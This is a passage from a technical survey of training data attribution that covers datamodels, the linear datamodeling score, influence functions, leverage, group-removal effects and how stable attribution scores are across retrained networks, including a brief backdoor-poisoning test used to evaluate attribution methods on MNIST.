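| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
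|---|---|---|
| Fitted score of each copy | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Variance of the output | 0.1875 | 0.0099 |
| Variance the sum explains | 0.125 (67%) | 0.0018 (18%) |
| Typical (root-mean-square) error of the sum | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Predicted cost of removing both copies | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| True cost of removing both copies | 1 | 1 |

Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0 in the full training set and a Shapley value of 0.5, like the two triangles that support the same boundary. One copy can correctly score 0, 0.1 or 0.5 because each score averages over different contexts.

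Zhang and colleagues derived how fitted scores change with p when higher-order effects are small. An example's score is roughly its effect near the full training set, minus (1 − p) times the sum of its interactions with the other examples. Redundant examples have negative interactions, so their scores rise as the subsets get smaller, while complementary examples' scores fall. For the duplicates, the effect near the full set is 0 and the interaction is −1, so the score is again 1 − p.

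Ilyas and colleagues saw something similar in photographs. For one test image, datamodels fitted to 10% subsets of the data identified a set of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted to 50% subsets missed. When subsets are large, some of the near-duplicates are almost always present, so no single one seems to matter.

### Measuring the leftover without fitting a datamodel

Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to measure, with less computation, how much of a model's output a sum over its examples would leave out. They train two networks on overlapping subsets of the training set, multiply their outputs, and average the products over many such pairs. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how closely the two subsets match. Single-example terms contribute to the average in proportion to ρ, pairs of examples in proportion to ρ², triples in proportion to ρ³, and so on. Comparing averages at several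 values of ρ therefore separates the linear part from the interactions. The number of networks needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the size of the training set.

They applied this to 1,000 test examples. For almost half of them, the leftover was below 10% of the total, and the fit was worst for examples close to the boundary between classes. The total here is the average squared output, which includes the squared mean. An image that every network classifies with a large margin will therefore seem to have a good linear fit even if interactions cause most of the variation in its output. With the duplicates at p = 0.9, the leftover is only 0.8% of the average squared output but 82% of the variance. Dividing by the variance is the better way to measure whether scores explain the effect of changing the data.

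How additive a model appears also depends on which output is measured. Saunshi and colleagues consider a test image whose probability of a correct label follows an S-shaped curve as the share of related training images increases. Once most of those images are present, the probability is close to 1, and removing any one barely changes it, but removing many lowers it sharply. The logarithm of the odds of a correct label increases linearly with the number of images present, so it is exactly additive. A margin is also a kind of log-odds, which may help explain why linear datamodels fit margins so well. A good fit for margins therefore does not guarantee a good fit for accuracy, probability or loss.

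### The linear datamodeling score

Fitting a datamodel takes too many training runs for most purposes, so researchers more often check whether the scores from a cheaper method would work as one. The usual check is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which *TRAK* introduced in 2023. Zhu and Cangelosi set out the calculation, which for one target goes as follows:

1. Use the attribution method to compute a score for every training example.
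2. Draw M random subsets of the training set, train a model on each, and record its output on the target.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of its members.
4. Rank the subsets by measured output and by summed score, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (the Spearman correlation).

In symbols, with τᵢ for the score of example i,

LDS = the rank correlation between f(S₁), …, f(S_M) and the sums of τᵢ over S₁, …, S_M

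An LDS of 1 means the summed scores rank the retrained models in exactly the right order. The reported figure is usually an average over many targets. *Daunce* (2025), for example, uses 10,000 targets and 2,000 subsets, each with half the training data. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) trains several models on each subset to average out the effect of the seed. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), LDS is one of the most widely used measures in recent work, but it takes far too much compute to use for routinely tuning an attribution method.

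Half-size subsets of a large training set are about equally likely to contain neither of the two duplicates, only the first, only the second, or both. If each copy has a score of 0.5 and every other example has a score of 0, the summed scores in these four cases are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The LDS is about 0.82. No other fixed scores do better, because any sum that is higher with one copy than with none is higher still with both. Giving each copy a score of 0.1 or 100 would produce the same LDS, since only the order of the sums matters. The LDS is undefined for leave-one-out scores, because both copies score 0 and every subset has the same sum.

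### Does LDS reward the additive assumption?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that adding up individual effects can pick out the wrong group of examples, even in linear regression. They also ask whether a method with a higher LDS is better or just fits the additive assumption more closely, and they call for measures that capture how influence depends on context.

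Heidari and colleagues show how LDS can fail to validate a method that makes no errors. Suppose there are four groups of training data, and the model succeeds only if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Each group has a Shapley value of ¼, so the values of any two groups sum to ½. But four of the six possible pairs succeed and two fail. Because the sums are all equal, the LDS is undefined on subsets of two groups, even if the scores are exact and the datamodel they came from predicts every outcome perfectly.

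The same loss occurred when they retrained real models. On a task with eight groups, a kernel model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes. When they instead summed Shapley values computed from the same kernel model, the correlation fell to 0.386. LDS measures the second correlation, so what the kernel model learned about interactions does not count toward the score.

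*Concept-TRAK* (2025), which traces visual concepts in image generators to training images, rejects LDS for a different reason. Some attributes appear in over half of the training images, so a model trained on half the data is still trained on many images with the attribute. Its ability to generate the attribute may change sharply only after far more of those images are removed, and the subsets used in LDS would never leave out that many.

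A good reply to Hu and colleagues is that LDS uses additivity to make its predictions but checks them against models actually trained on subsets of the data. If examples interact strongly, the sums will rank those models badly and the LDS will be low. *FrED* (2026) accordingly presents LDS as a test of counterfactual prediction, or predicting what would have happened with different training data. A high LDS is evidence that summed scores can rank models trained on random subsets of the size tested.

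The objection is stronger when people use LDS to compare methods, because a method that represents interactions must discard them before it is scored. Heidari and colleagues address this by also testing each method's direct predictions on the same subsets. They also measure the size of the errors, which a rank correlation ignores.

### Random subsets and chosen groups

A good fit on random subsets, measured by LDS or squared error, is weak evidence that a model can predict the effect of removing a particular group, because random subsets rarely leave a whole group out. In the duplicates example with p = 0.9, only 1% of subsets lack both copies. The linear fit predicts 0.81 for those subsets when the true output is 0, yet its typical error over all subsets is just 0.09. With ten near-copies, about one half-size subset in a thousand would lack all ten, so an LDS test with 2,000 subsets would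 include about two. Large errors on such subsets barely affect the average, but these are the subsets created by deleting every copy of a passage or everything from one contributor.

Saunshi and colleagues put a limit on how bad this can get. They compare the average effect of deleting a group of k examples from a random subset with the effect that the fitted scores predict. The difference can be as large as

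(1 − p)^(−k/2) × the typical error of the linear fit

For half-size subsets, that is 32 times the typical error for a group of ten and 1,024 times for a group of twenty. This is an upper bound, and real networks may stay far below it. Saunshi and colleagues note that in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the effect of removing images grew at most in proportion to their number. But they also construct a case with exponential growth, in which the model succeeds only if it was trained on more than half of a set of related examples. When random subsets usually contain most of the set, removing one example almost never matters, but removing many makes the model fail.

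The same problem appears in Heidari and colleagues' networks trained on chained additions. With 1,024 subsets, the predictor with selected pairs and triples had less than half the average error of the plain sum, 0.271 against 0.669. But when they removed every group that taught one addition, that predictor's error was more than twice the plain sum's, 6.29 against 2.74, so choosing a predictor by its average fit would have given a worse prediction for that removal.

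The 0.96 correlation on CIFAR-10 is evidence that sums can predict the effects of chosen groups, but it pools helpful and harmful groups of 10 to 1,280 examples. Large groups tend to have large effects, which raises a pooled correlation even when predictions for groups of similar size are much less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues did not expect their datamodels to be accurate for every subset. They found that datamodels fitted to different fractions of the data were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

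## Estimating the effect of removing a group of examples

Someone who wants to delete one contributor's data, or every copy of a passage, needs to predict the effect of removing that particular group. Linear regression has an exact formula for this effect, so it is easy to see where adding up the examples' individual influences gives the wrong answer. Training also has a single solution, so neither randomness nor a non-convex loss can explain a failure of additivity.

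This example uses the same four chairs, but the target is now the predicted height of the 10 kg chair instead of the squared error. The prediction is linear in the parameters, so linearising the target causes no error. As before, an effect is the target with the data minus the target without it, so a negative effect means that removing the data raises the prediction.

### Leverage and single removals

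Describe each example i by a list of features xᵢ, which starts with a 1 to allow for an intercept, and a label yᵢ. Let K be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all examples, which is the Hessian of the squared loss up to a constant factor. The leverage of example i is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ K⁻¹ xᵢ

An example's leverage, hᵢ, measures how strongly it pulls the fit towards itself. If we raised the label of one chair by 1 cm and refitted the line, the line would rise by hᵢ cm at that chair's weight. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of fitted parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For four chairs and a line with two parameters, the average is 0.5, but the lightest chair has a leverage of 0.986 and the others have 0.29, 0.33 and 0.40.

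Let eᵢ be the residual, the label minus the fitted prediction, and let sᵢ = x_testᵀ K⁻¹ xᵢ be the rise in the test prediction when label i rises by one unit. Then

influence estimate = sᵢeᵢ

exact effect = sᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Dividing by 1 − hᵢ corrects for example i's pull on its own prediction. Suppose we replace the example's label with the value that the other examples alone would predict for it. The example then lies exactly on their line, so refitting gives the same line as deleting the example. Deleting example i therefore has the same effect as moving its label by dᵢ, the gap between the label and the others' prediction. With its original label, the example pulls the fit towards itself by hᵢdᵢ, which leaves a residual of eᵢ = dᵢ − hᵢdᵢ. Solving for dᵢ gives eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), and the test prediction moves by sᵢ times that.

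The lightest chair has a residual of 0.41 cm, yet it lies 30 cm above the line fitted to the other three. Its factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) is 73, which explains why the influence function predicted a change of 0.07 cm when the true change was 4.8 cm.

Hu and colleagues prove that, even in linear models, the missing factor can put the wrong example at the top of a ranking. They note that researchers had widely regarded influence functions as accurate for these models. In their setting, all but two labels lie exactly on a plane, and the two exceptions have different leverages. For some ratio between the two errors, and a test point that depends on that ratio, the influence estimates rank the less influential example first. The same happens for a range of nearby test points.

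### Removing two examples

The cross-leverage of two examples is hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ K⁻¹ xⱼ, the amount by which the fit at one of them moves when the label of the other rises by one unit. If Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the exact single effects, the exact joint effect is

[(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(Eᵢ + Eⱼ) + hᵢⱼ(sᵢeⱼ + sⱼeᵢ)] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²]

When the cross-leverage is zero, the formula reduces to Eᵢ + Eⱼ. The table gives its results for four pairs of chairs, as effects on the predicted height in centimetres.

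| Chairs removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of exact single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg and 8.5 kg | −0.9 | −6.0 | −4.8 |
| 8.5 kg and 9 kg | −0.9 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| 8.5 kg and 9.5 kg | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 9 kg and 9.5 kg | +0.9 | +1.6 | +3.4 |

It helps to remove the two examples one after the other. Once example i has gone, the leverage and residual of example j become

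new leverage = hⱼ + hᵢⱼ² / (1 − hᵢ)

new residual = eⱼ + hᵢⱼeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

and sⱼ changes in the same way as the residual, with sᵢ in place of eᵢ. The leverage can only rise, because fewer examples are left to hold the fit in place. Hu and colleagues use the name amplification for the case in which the joint effect of a group is much larger than the sum of its members' effects. In the formula, amplification comes from the term hᵢⱼ², which shrinks the denominator.

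The residual can grow, shrink or change sign. Once the 3 kg chair is removed, the other three chairs lie on a line, so the residual of the 8.5 kg chair falls to zero and removing that chair too changes nothing. In other data the residual changes sign, so the second removal undoes part of the effect of the first. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation, which they define as a group having a smaller effect than one of its subsets.

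Amplification and cancellation can each make a ranking based on exact single effects fail. For amplification, Hu and colleagues give each of the two exceptional examples c identical copies. They prove that, whenever the leverages differ, some ratio of the errors makes the top c scores miss the most influential group of size c. For cancellation, they need only one copy of each exceptional example and a nonzero cross-leverage. Some ratio of the errors then gives both examples the highest positive single effects, although removing both has less effect than removing one of them. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur. If every cross-leverage is zero, the ranking always finds the most influential group.

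### Copies of one example

Amplification is easiest to calculate for exact duplicates. If the data contain c copies of an example, each with leverage h, the cross-leverage between any two copies is also h. The copies act together like one example with leverage ch, so removing all of them has the effect c·s·e/(1 − ch). The ratio to the effect of removing one copy is

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

If a training set contains five copies of an example, each with a leverage of 0.1, removing all five has 9 times the effect of removing one. Adding up the five exact single effects gives only 5 times, and adding up the influence estimates gives 4.5 times, half the true value. When one copy is removed, the other four keep the line almost where it was. Removing all five also removes half of the curvature in their direction, which a sum of single effects leaves out. With c copies of leverage h, the ratio of the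 group effect to the single effect grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. For five copies with a leverage of 0.19, it is 81.

Duplicates can also reverse a ranking. Suppose each of these five copies has an influence estimate of 1, and each copy in a second set of five has an influence estimate of 1.5 and a leverage of 0.01. The exact effect of removing one copy is 1.11 for the first set and 1.52 for the second, so a ranking by single effects puts the second set first. But removing all five copies has a larger effect for the first set, 10 compared with 7.9.

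### Masking

Statisticians met the same problem when looking for outliers. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, described a "bewilderingly large number" of proposed measures for single observations. Such measures are prone to masking, in which one outlier hides the impact of another. The two triangles that support the same boundary mask each other.

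*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) distinguishes two ways single scores can mislead. Influence is joint when examples with little effect individually have a large effect together, and masked when an example's effect appears only after other examples are removed. The influence of the 9 kg chair is clearly masked. Its single effect is −0.08 cm, the smallest of the four. Removing the 9.5 kg chair changes the 9 kg chair's residual from −0.14 to +1.24 cm and raises its leverage from 0.33 to 0.55. Its effect is then +1.75 cm, larger than any single effect except the lightest chair's.

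Masking matters most when an analyst searches for a damaging group instead of starting with one. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes a microcredit study in which Broderick and colleagues found that removing 15 of more than 16,500 households reversed the conclusion. Trying every group of 16 households at one second per analysis would take more than 10⁴⁶ years. The usual shortcut is to score each household and add up the highest scores.

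Huang and colleagues found that this shortcut can miss a decisive group containing less than 1% of the data, even in a regression with one feature and an intercept. It can fail, for example, when the data include a single point with very high leverage and a small residual, like the lightest chair, or a small clump of points far from the rest, like the duplicates. A small group that would overturn a result may therefore exist even if a search by summed scores doesn't find one. Refitting after each deletion passed all of their tests but took much more computation.

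### Why sums still rank many real groups correctly

Despite these examples, the most careful test on real data found that summed influence estimates can be useful for large groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets, with a penalty on large weights. The datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. The training sets ranged from 1,800 to 55,000 examples.

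They tried to make the estimates fail by building about 1,700 groups for each dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of similar examples or similar gradients, and others came from the examples with the most positive or most negative scores for a given test point. Random groups served as a comparison. They retrained the model without each group and compared the measured effect with the sum of the influence estimates for the group's examples.

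The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, whether the target was a test prediction, a test loss or the loss on the removed examples themselves. For the last target, the group influence is not a sum of fixed scores, so Koh and colleagues calculated it separately for each group. The estimated effects were often badly wrong in size and nearly always too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The logistic loss curves upwards, so a straight-line estimate lies below it and therefore understates increases in the loss and can overstate decreases.

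Pooling small and large groups raises the correlation, as it did for datamodels. Koh and colleagues partly guarded against this by including small groups with both high and low average scores. They also tested naturally occurring groups. The rank correlation was about 1 for sets of sentences labelled by the same rule. In a dataset of nearly 400,000 sentence pairs, grouped by the crowdworker who wrote them, it was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the test text. The summed scores were accurate enough to show that the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence.

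Koh and colleagues left open why the ranking was so accurate when the estimated sizes were not. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, offer an explanation based on the factor 1/(1 − h), which is never below 1, so leaving it out makes the estimates too small. If the factor is about the same for most examples, most estimates shrink by about the same proportion and their order is largely preserved. Similarly, if every group of duplicates supplies 30% of the curvature in its own direction, all the sums are 30% too low and the ranking is still correct. The ranking fails when one group supplies 50% and another 5%, as in the reversed example above.

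A penalty on large weights narrows these differences because it adds curvature that remains when examples are removed. For copies of a single example, Koh and colleagues prove that the ratio of a more accurate estimate, the Newton step, to the influence estimate lies between 1 and 1 + σ/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and σ is the largest curvature of the training loss. Rank correlations rose in their experiments as they increased λ. But σ/λ was large for the penalties they used, so the bound allowed much worse rankings than they observed. The good rankings therefore depend on some property of the data that the proof doesn't account for.

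### Cases in which the ranking fails

Koh and colleagues built two counterexamples to show that influence estimates can rank groups in the wrong order. One uses four distinct points in a plane, two on each axis, with many copies of each. They chose the points' distances from the origin so that the correction factor grew quickly as copies were removed along one axis and slowly along the other. A plot of the influence estimates against the Newton estimates showed two separate lines, so a group with a low influence estimate could have a larger effect than a group with a high one.

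The other counterexample arises because removing a group reduces curvature more in some directions than in others, so the parameters can move in a different direction from the predicted one, as well as further. A test prediction may be insensitive to the predicted movement but sensitive to the actual one. Koh and colleagues drew 120 training points with 60 features and selected the 120 pairs for which the two directions differed most. They then solved for a test point that made the two sets of estimates nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the estimates even had opposite signs. Because they chose both the pairs and the test point to produce this result, it shows that such a failure is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

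Rubinstein and Hopkins found in ordinary data that removing a group with a higher influence estimate did not always have a larger effect. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, using 2,048 features from an existing image network. The relationship between the estimate and the measured effect depended on how the removed group was chosen. An analyst comparing groups chosen in different ways, such as a cluster of near-duplicates and a random sample, should therefore trust the ranking less than when all the groups are chosen the same way.

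The ratio of features to examples can indicate in advance when influence estimates will be inaccurate. In an unpenalised regression with 512 features, the average leverage is 0.013 for 40,000 examples and 0.32 for 1,600. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that influence estimates became steadily less accurate as they cut a collection of 40,000 film reviews with 512 features down to smaller samples.

### Four approximations to one formula

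For a group S of k examples, put the leverages and cross-leverages in a k × k matrix P, with leverages on the diagonal. Hu and colleagues give the exact effect on a linear prediction, which in the present notation is

joint effect = s_Sᵀ (I − P)⁻¹ e_S

where s_S and e_S list the sensitivities and residuals of the group. The inverse expands into a series,

(I − P)⁻¹ = I + P + P² + P³ + …

and the available estimates differ in how much of this they keep. Keeping only I gives the sum of influence estimates. Keeping the diagonal of P and inverting gives the sum of exact single effects. The interactions are all in the off-diagonal entries. If P has an eigenvalue close to 1, the group supplies nearly all the curvature in some direction, and no sum of separate scores is safe.

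**The Newton step.** *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) gives the same exact answer in a different form, which also holds for a regression with a squared penalty on the weights. It multiplies the group's features and residuals by the inverse curvature of the examples that remain. For a general loss, this calculation is a single Newton step from the trained parameters:

parameters without S ≈ θ̂ + (Hessian of the loss on the remaining examples)⁻¹ × (sum of the group's gradients)

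where the Hessian is that of the summed loss instead of the average. The influence estimate is identical except that its Hessian still includes the group. The Newton step is exact for squared loss, whose curvature is the same everywhere. For logistic regression it leaves an error, because curvature changes as the parameters move. Koh and colleagues nevertheless found it close to the measured effect on most of their datasets, with the largest errors on the hospital data.

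This estimate requires a new Hessian and a new inverse for every group. Direct inversion takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. In a linear regression, inverting I − P instead is faster if the group has fewer members than the model has parameters. With either method, a group's estimated effect is no longer the sum of its members' estimated effects, so we can't find the most influential group by sorting examples by their individual effects.

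Basu and colleagues correct the first-order sum by adding second-order terms, each the product of one example's gradient and the curvature contributed by another. In linear regression, this corresponds to keeping I + P, apart from an adjustment that keeps the weights of the remaining examples adding up to one.

Basu and colleagues tested groups containing between 1.6% and 60% of the handwritten digits, mainly for test images that the model misclassified. When they removed more than 36% of the data at random, the correlation with measured effects nearly always improved by over 40%. For groups of digits from the same class, even small ones, it improved by at least 15%. Computing the term takes one more multiplication by the Hessian than the first-order estimate. With the term included, finding the most influential group becomes a quadratic optimisation problem, which they solve approximately.

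**Rescaled influence functions.** Rubinstein and Hopkins keep additivity and correct only the single scores. They compute a separate Newton step for each example and add the steps up:

rescaled estimate for S = the sum, over i in S, of (Hessian without i)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

In logistic regression this amounts to dividing each influence estimate by 1 − hᵢ, with the leverage now defined as

hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) · xᵢᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ

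where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability and H is the Hessian of the summed loss. Finding the leverage takes one multiplication by the inverse Hessian per example. After that, any group costs only a sum. For linear regression, Huang and colleagues credit Kuschnig and colleagues with adding up exact single effects in this way in 2021.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates on five classification tasks with images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. In almost every case, the rescaled sums were close to the measured effects, while the plain sums were too small. The rescaled sums also ranked the groups of cat and dog photographs correctly. Some error remained for the sound recordings. All five tasks used logistic regression on fixed features.

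The table shows each estimate for five duplicates in a linear regression, as a multiple of the exact effect of removing one copy. The second-order row uses I + P without the weight adjustment.

| Estimate | h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.19 | Additive? | Main cost for each new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence estimates | 4.95 | 4.5 | 4.05 | Yes | A sum |
| Sum of rescaled estimates | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | A sum, once the leverages are known |
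| Second-order estimate | 5.20 | 6.75 | 7.9 | No | One extra multiplication by the Hessian |
| Newton step (exact here) | 5.21 | 9 | 81 | No | A new inverse |

The choice of method hardly matters when leverage is low, but only the Newton step is right when leverage is high. Rescaling barely helps at high leverage because the error comes from the other copies, and each rescaled score accounts for removing only one copy.

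The theory behind rescaling excludes such groups because Rubinstein and Hopkins assume that the curvature contributed by different examples points in nearly unrelated directions, which in regression means small cross-leverages. If every leverage and cross-leverage is at most 0.1, their guarantee covers groups of up to four examples, so it does not cover the five duplicates. For random data with n examples and d features, they estimate that rescaled sums stay close to the Newton step as long as the group is much smaller than n/√d. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, that means groups much smaller than 1,000. Near-copies of a passage can violate this assumption in a dataset of any size if they supply most of what the model learns about something.

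### How accurate the Newton step is

The corrections all approximate the Newton step, so they can be no better justified than the step itself. Earlier proofs of its accuracy assumed that the training loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount at every setting of the parameters. Logistic regression violates this assumption because its curvature approaches zero as the weights grow and the predictions become certain. Adding a penalty of strength λ guarantees a minimum curvature, but the resulting error bounds are proportional to 1/λ³. With the small penalties people use in practice, these bounds are too loose to explain why the Newton step is more accurate than influence functions.

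Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, need conditions only near the step. The loss on the remaining examples must curve upwards throughout a region around the point where the step ends, and its curvature must change little along the way. The argument runs as follows. A Newton step would land exactly on the minimum if the curvature stayed constant, so a small change in curvature leaves only a small gradient at the end point. Moving away from that point, the loss soon rises faster than this gradient could lower it. A minimum must therefore lie nearby, at a distance no greater than

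(bound on the leftover gradient) / (minimum curvature in the region)

If the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model. Some earlier proofs required knowing the retrained model's parameters, but a user can check the conditions here without them.

They then work out how the errors grow for logistic regression on random Gaussian features when n is much larger than both d² and k². They leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

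| Typical distance in parameters | Random group of k examples | Worst group of k examples |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | (k^1.5 · d^0.5 + k^0.5 · d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5 · d^1.5)/n² |

The Newton step is clearly more accurate than the influence estimate when the model has many more features than the group has examples. For 400 features and a random group of 4 examples, the influence estimate is about ten times further from the Newton step than the Newton step is from the retrained model. For the worst group, this advantage disappears once the group has more examples than the model has features, because both errors then grow like k²/n². These errors are distances between parameter vectors, so they do not measure how much any particular prediction changes.

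The same analysis shows an error that rescaling each example cannot fix. Removing a random half of a large dataset roughly halves the curvature in every direction, although no single removal changes it noticeably. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct this by multiplying the rescaled sum by n/(n − k), which is 2 when half the data is removed. This second rescaling takes almost no extra computation, and groups of a fixed size can still be ranked by a sum over their examples. The resulting estimate was about as accurate as the Newton step for random removals on synthetic data and film reviews. The correction makes almost no difference when five duplicates are removed from thousands of examples, because the factor is close to 1. Even the worst groups in the table contain no near-copies, because they come from random data.

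For a neural network the guarantee is weaker. The loss on the remaining examples may have a minimum close to the Newton step, but training may not reach it. Schioppa and colleagues met this obstacle when they retrained from a shared starting point. Basu and colleagues tested first-order and second-order sums on a small network with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits. Neither sum correlated significantly with the measured effects of removing groups, and the second-order term improved the result only marginally.

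## Checking whether scores survive retraining

Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds make some different errors. If an influence score is a property of the training example, it should be much the same in both networks. Comparing scores across retrained models therefore tests state independence directly.

### Scoring the same examples in several models

The test has four steps:

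1. Train several models on identical data, changing only the initial values, the data order or the batch size.
2. In each model, score the same training examples for the same test examples.
3. For each test example, correlate the scores from one model with the scores from another.
4. Compare the top tenths of the two lists. Two unrelated lists would share about 10% of them.

K and Søgaard ran this test in 2021 on two small tasks. One was to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images and 200 test images. The other was to tell the letters A and B apart, with about 800 training images. Their small image networks were right 95% to 100% of the time. For each source of variation, they compared six pairs of models.

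Three of the scores use only the final model. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the training and test gradients, and Grad-Cos does the same after scaling both to unit length. Representer point selection compares how the last hidden layer represents the two examples, and weights the result by how strongly the training loss responds to the model's output. The table gives the results for the digits. Ideal TracIn has no entry for batch size because it requires batches of one example.

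| Score | Correlation, new initial values | Correlation, new data order | Correlation, new batch size | Shared top tenth, new initial values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.147 | 19% |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 26% |
| Ideal TracIn | 0.574 | 0.354 | – | 55% |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 56% |
| Representer point selection | 0.862 | 0.972 | 0.936 | 62% |
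| Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.901 | 59% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 55% |

Leave-one-out effects and influence functions each gave scores that hardly agreed from one model to the next. On the letters, the correlation across initial values was 0.008 for leave-one-out effects and 0.000 for influence functions. The top tenths by leave-one-out effect shared 12% of their members, close to the 10% expected by chance. K and Søgaard measured each leave-one-out effect by retraining from the same initial values with and without the example, so the two runs were closely matched, but the effects still did not carry over to models with other initial values.

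The correlations don't show how much the top tenths overlap. Grad-Cos had a correlation of 0.955, yet nearly half of its top tenth changed with the initial values. Influence functions had almost no correlation, but the overlap between their top tenths was well above chance. This can happen if the same examples get scores of large magnitude in every model but the signs vary, because some of those examples will have positive scores in both models by chance and land in both top tenths.

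Ideal TracIn was especially sensitive to data order. After reordering, only 19% of the examples in its top tenth were the same for two models, compared with 79% for the checkpoint version, which doesn't follow individual steps. Even a small reordering can matter. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped the first two images of one class in an MNIST training run and left the rest of the order unchanged. One of the two images had a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

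These networks were tiny, and the result for influence functions may partly reflect a fragile calculation. K and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian and found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot. Agreement can be much better for other models, such as those in *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which train on synthetic tables to make predictions about tabular data. Across different seeds and checkpoints, the stability of the rankings was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Grouping the training data by the process that generated it raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. Grouping helps when examples from the same source are interchangeable, because small changes then reorder the examples but not the sources.

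### Averaging over models

K and Søgaard's remedy was expected influence, which is an example's average score across models trained with different initial values and data orders. To see whether the averages were stable, they compared averages from two separate sets of 20 models. For TracIn with checkpoints, the correlation on the digits was 0.811 between single models and 0.939 between the averages. For influence functions it stayed near zero, at 0.008 and 0.005.

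Averaging raised the agreement for leave-one-out effects on the digits from 0.238 to 0.595, but their rank correlation reached only 0.130. A few images with large effects probably produced most of the agreement. Averaging made no difference on the letters.

A simple model shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part with variance S and a part with variance N that changes independently from run to run. Two single models then have a correlation of ρ = S/(S + N), and two averages over m models have a correlation of

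S / (S + N/m) = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation above 0.9 takes only three models when ρ is 0.782, but about 200 when ρ is 0.043. For influence functions, a true ρ of 0.008 would have given a correlation of only 0.14 with 20 models. The near-zero result is therefore no evidence of a stable part, but 20 models were too few to rule out a small one.

### Stable scores that miss what matters

A stable score can still be useless. For example, a score that compared raw pixels and ignored the model would be the same after every retraining but would provide no information about what any model had learned. K and Søgaard therefore also checked whether scores identify examples known to matter.

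They used a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in the training data. They added the trigger to 100 training images of 0 and changed their labels to 1, so that the model would learn to classify any image with the trigger as 1. For a test image of 0 with the trigger, the poisoned training images should score higher than the clean ones.

The averaged scores from every method passed this test on the digits, but only those from Grad-Cos and the two versions of TracIn also passed on the letters. Representer point selection failed on the letters even though its averaged scores (0.943) were about as stable as those of TracIn with checkpoints (0.944). K and Søgaard describe their most stable methods as the worst performers on this test. That fits representer point selection and Grad-Dot, but not Grad-Cos, which passed on both tasks.

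Passing the test also shows fairly little, because a method could pass without being able to rank ordinary examples individually. The test compares the average score of the poisoned digits with the average for clean images, and the poisoned digits made up a tenth of the training set.

### When the noise is larger than the effect

An average doesn't show how much the effect varies. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat the score as a random variable with a mean and a spread over training runs. They found that the spread of the leave-one-out effect was often larger than its typical size.

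The study used datasets small enough to cover every pair of training and test examples: 150 training images of three digits, and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. It trained ten networks on each full dataset and ten more with each training image removed, keeping the last five checkpoints of each network. It then used a t-test to check whether the mean effect differed from zero. A high p-value means noise alone could easily have produced the observed effect.

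| Data | What varied | Average p-value of the leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Batches only | 0.025 |
| Digits | Initial values | 0.331 |
| Photographs | Batches only | 0.487 |
| Photographs | Initial values | 0.692 |

Initial values caused more noise than the batches did, and larger models were noisier. When only the batches varied, adding a third layer to the digit network raised the average p-value from 0.025 to 0.370. The average was 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger model with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network.

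The p-values are only a rough guide. The test compares all 50 checkpoints trained with an example against all 50 trained without it and treats the 2,500 differences as independent, which they can't be. A p-value also depends on the number of runs. If the mean effect is not exactly zero, enough runs will make it significant, even when the effect is too small to notice in any one model.

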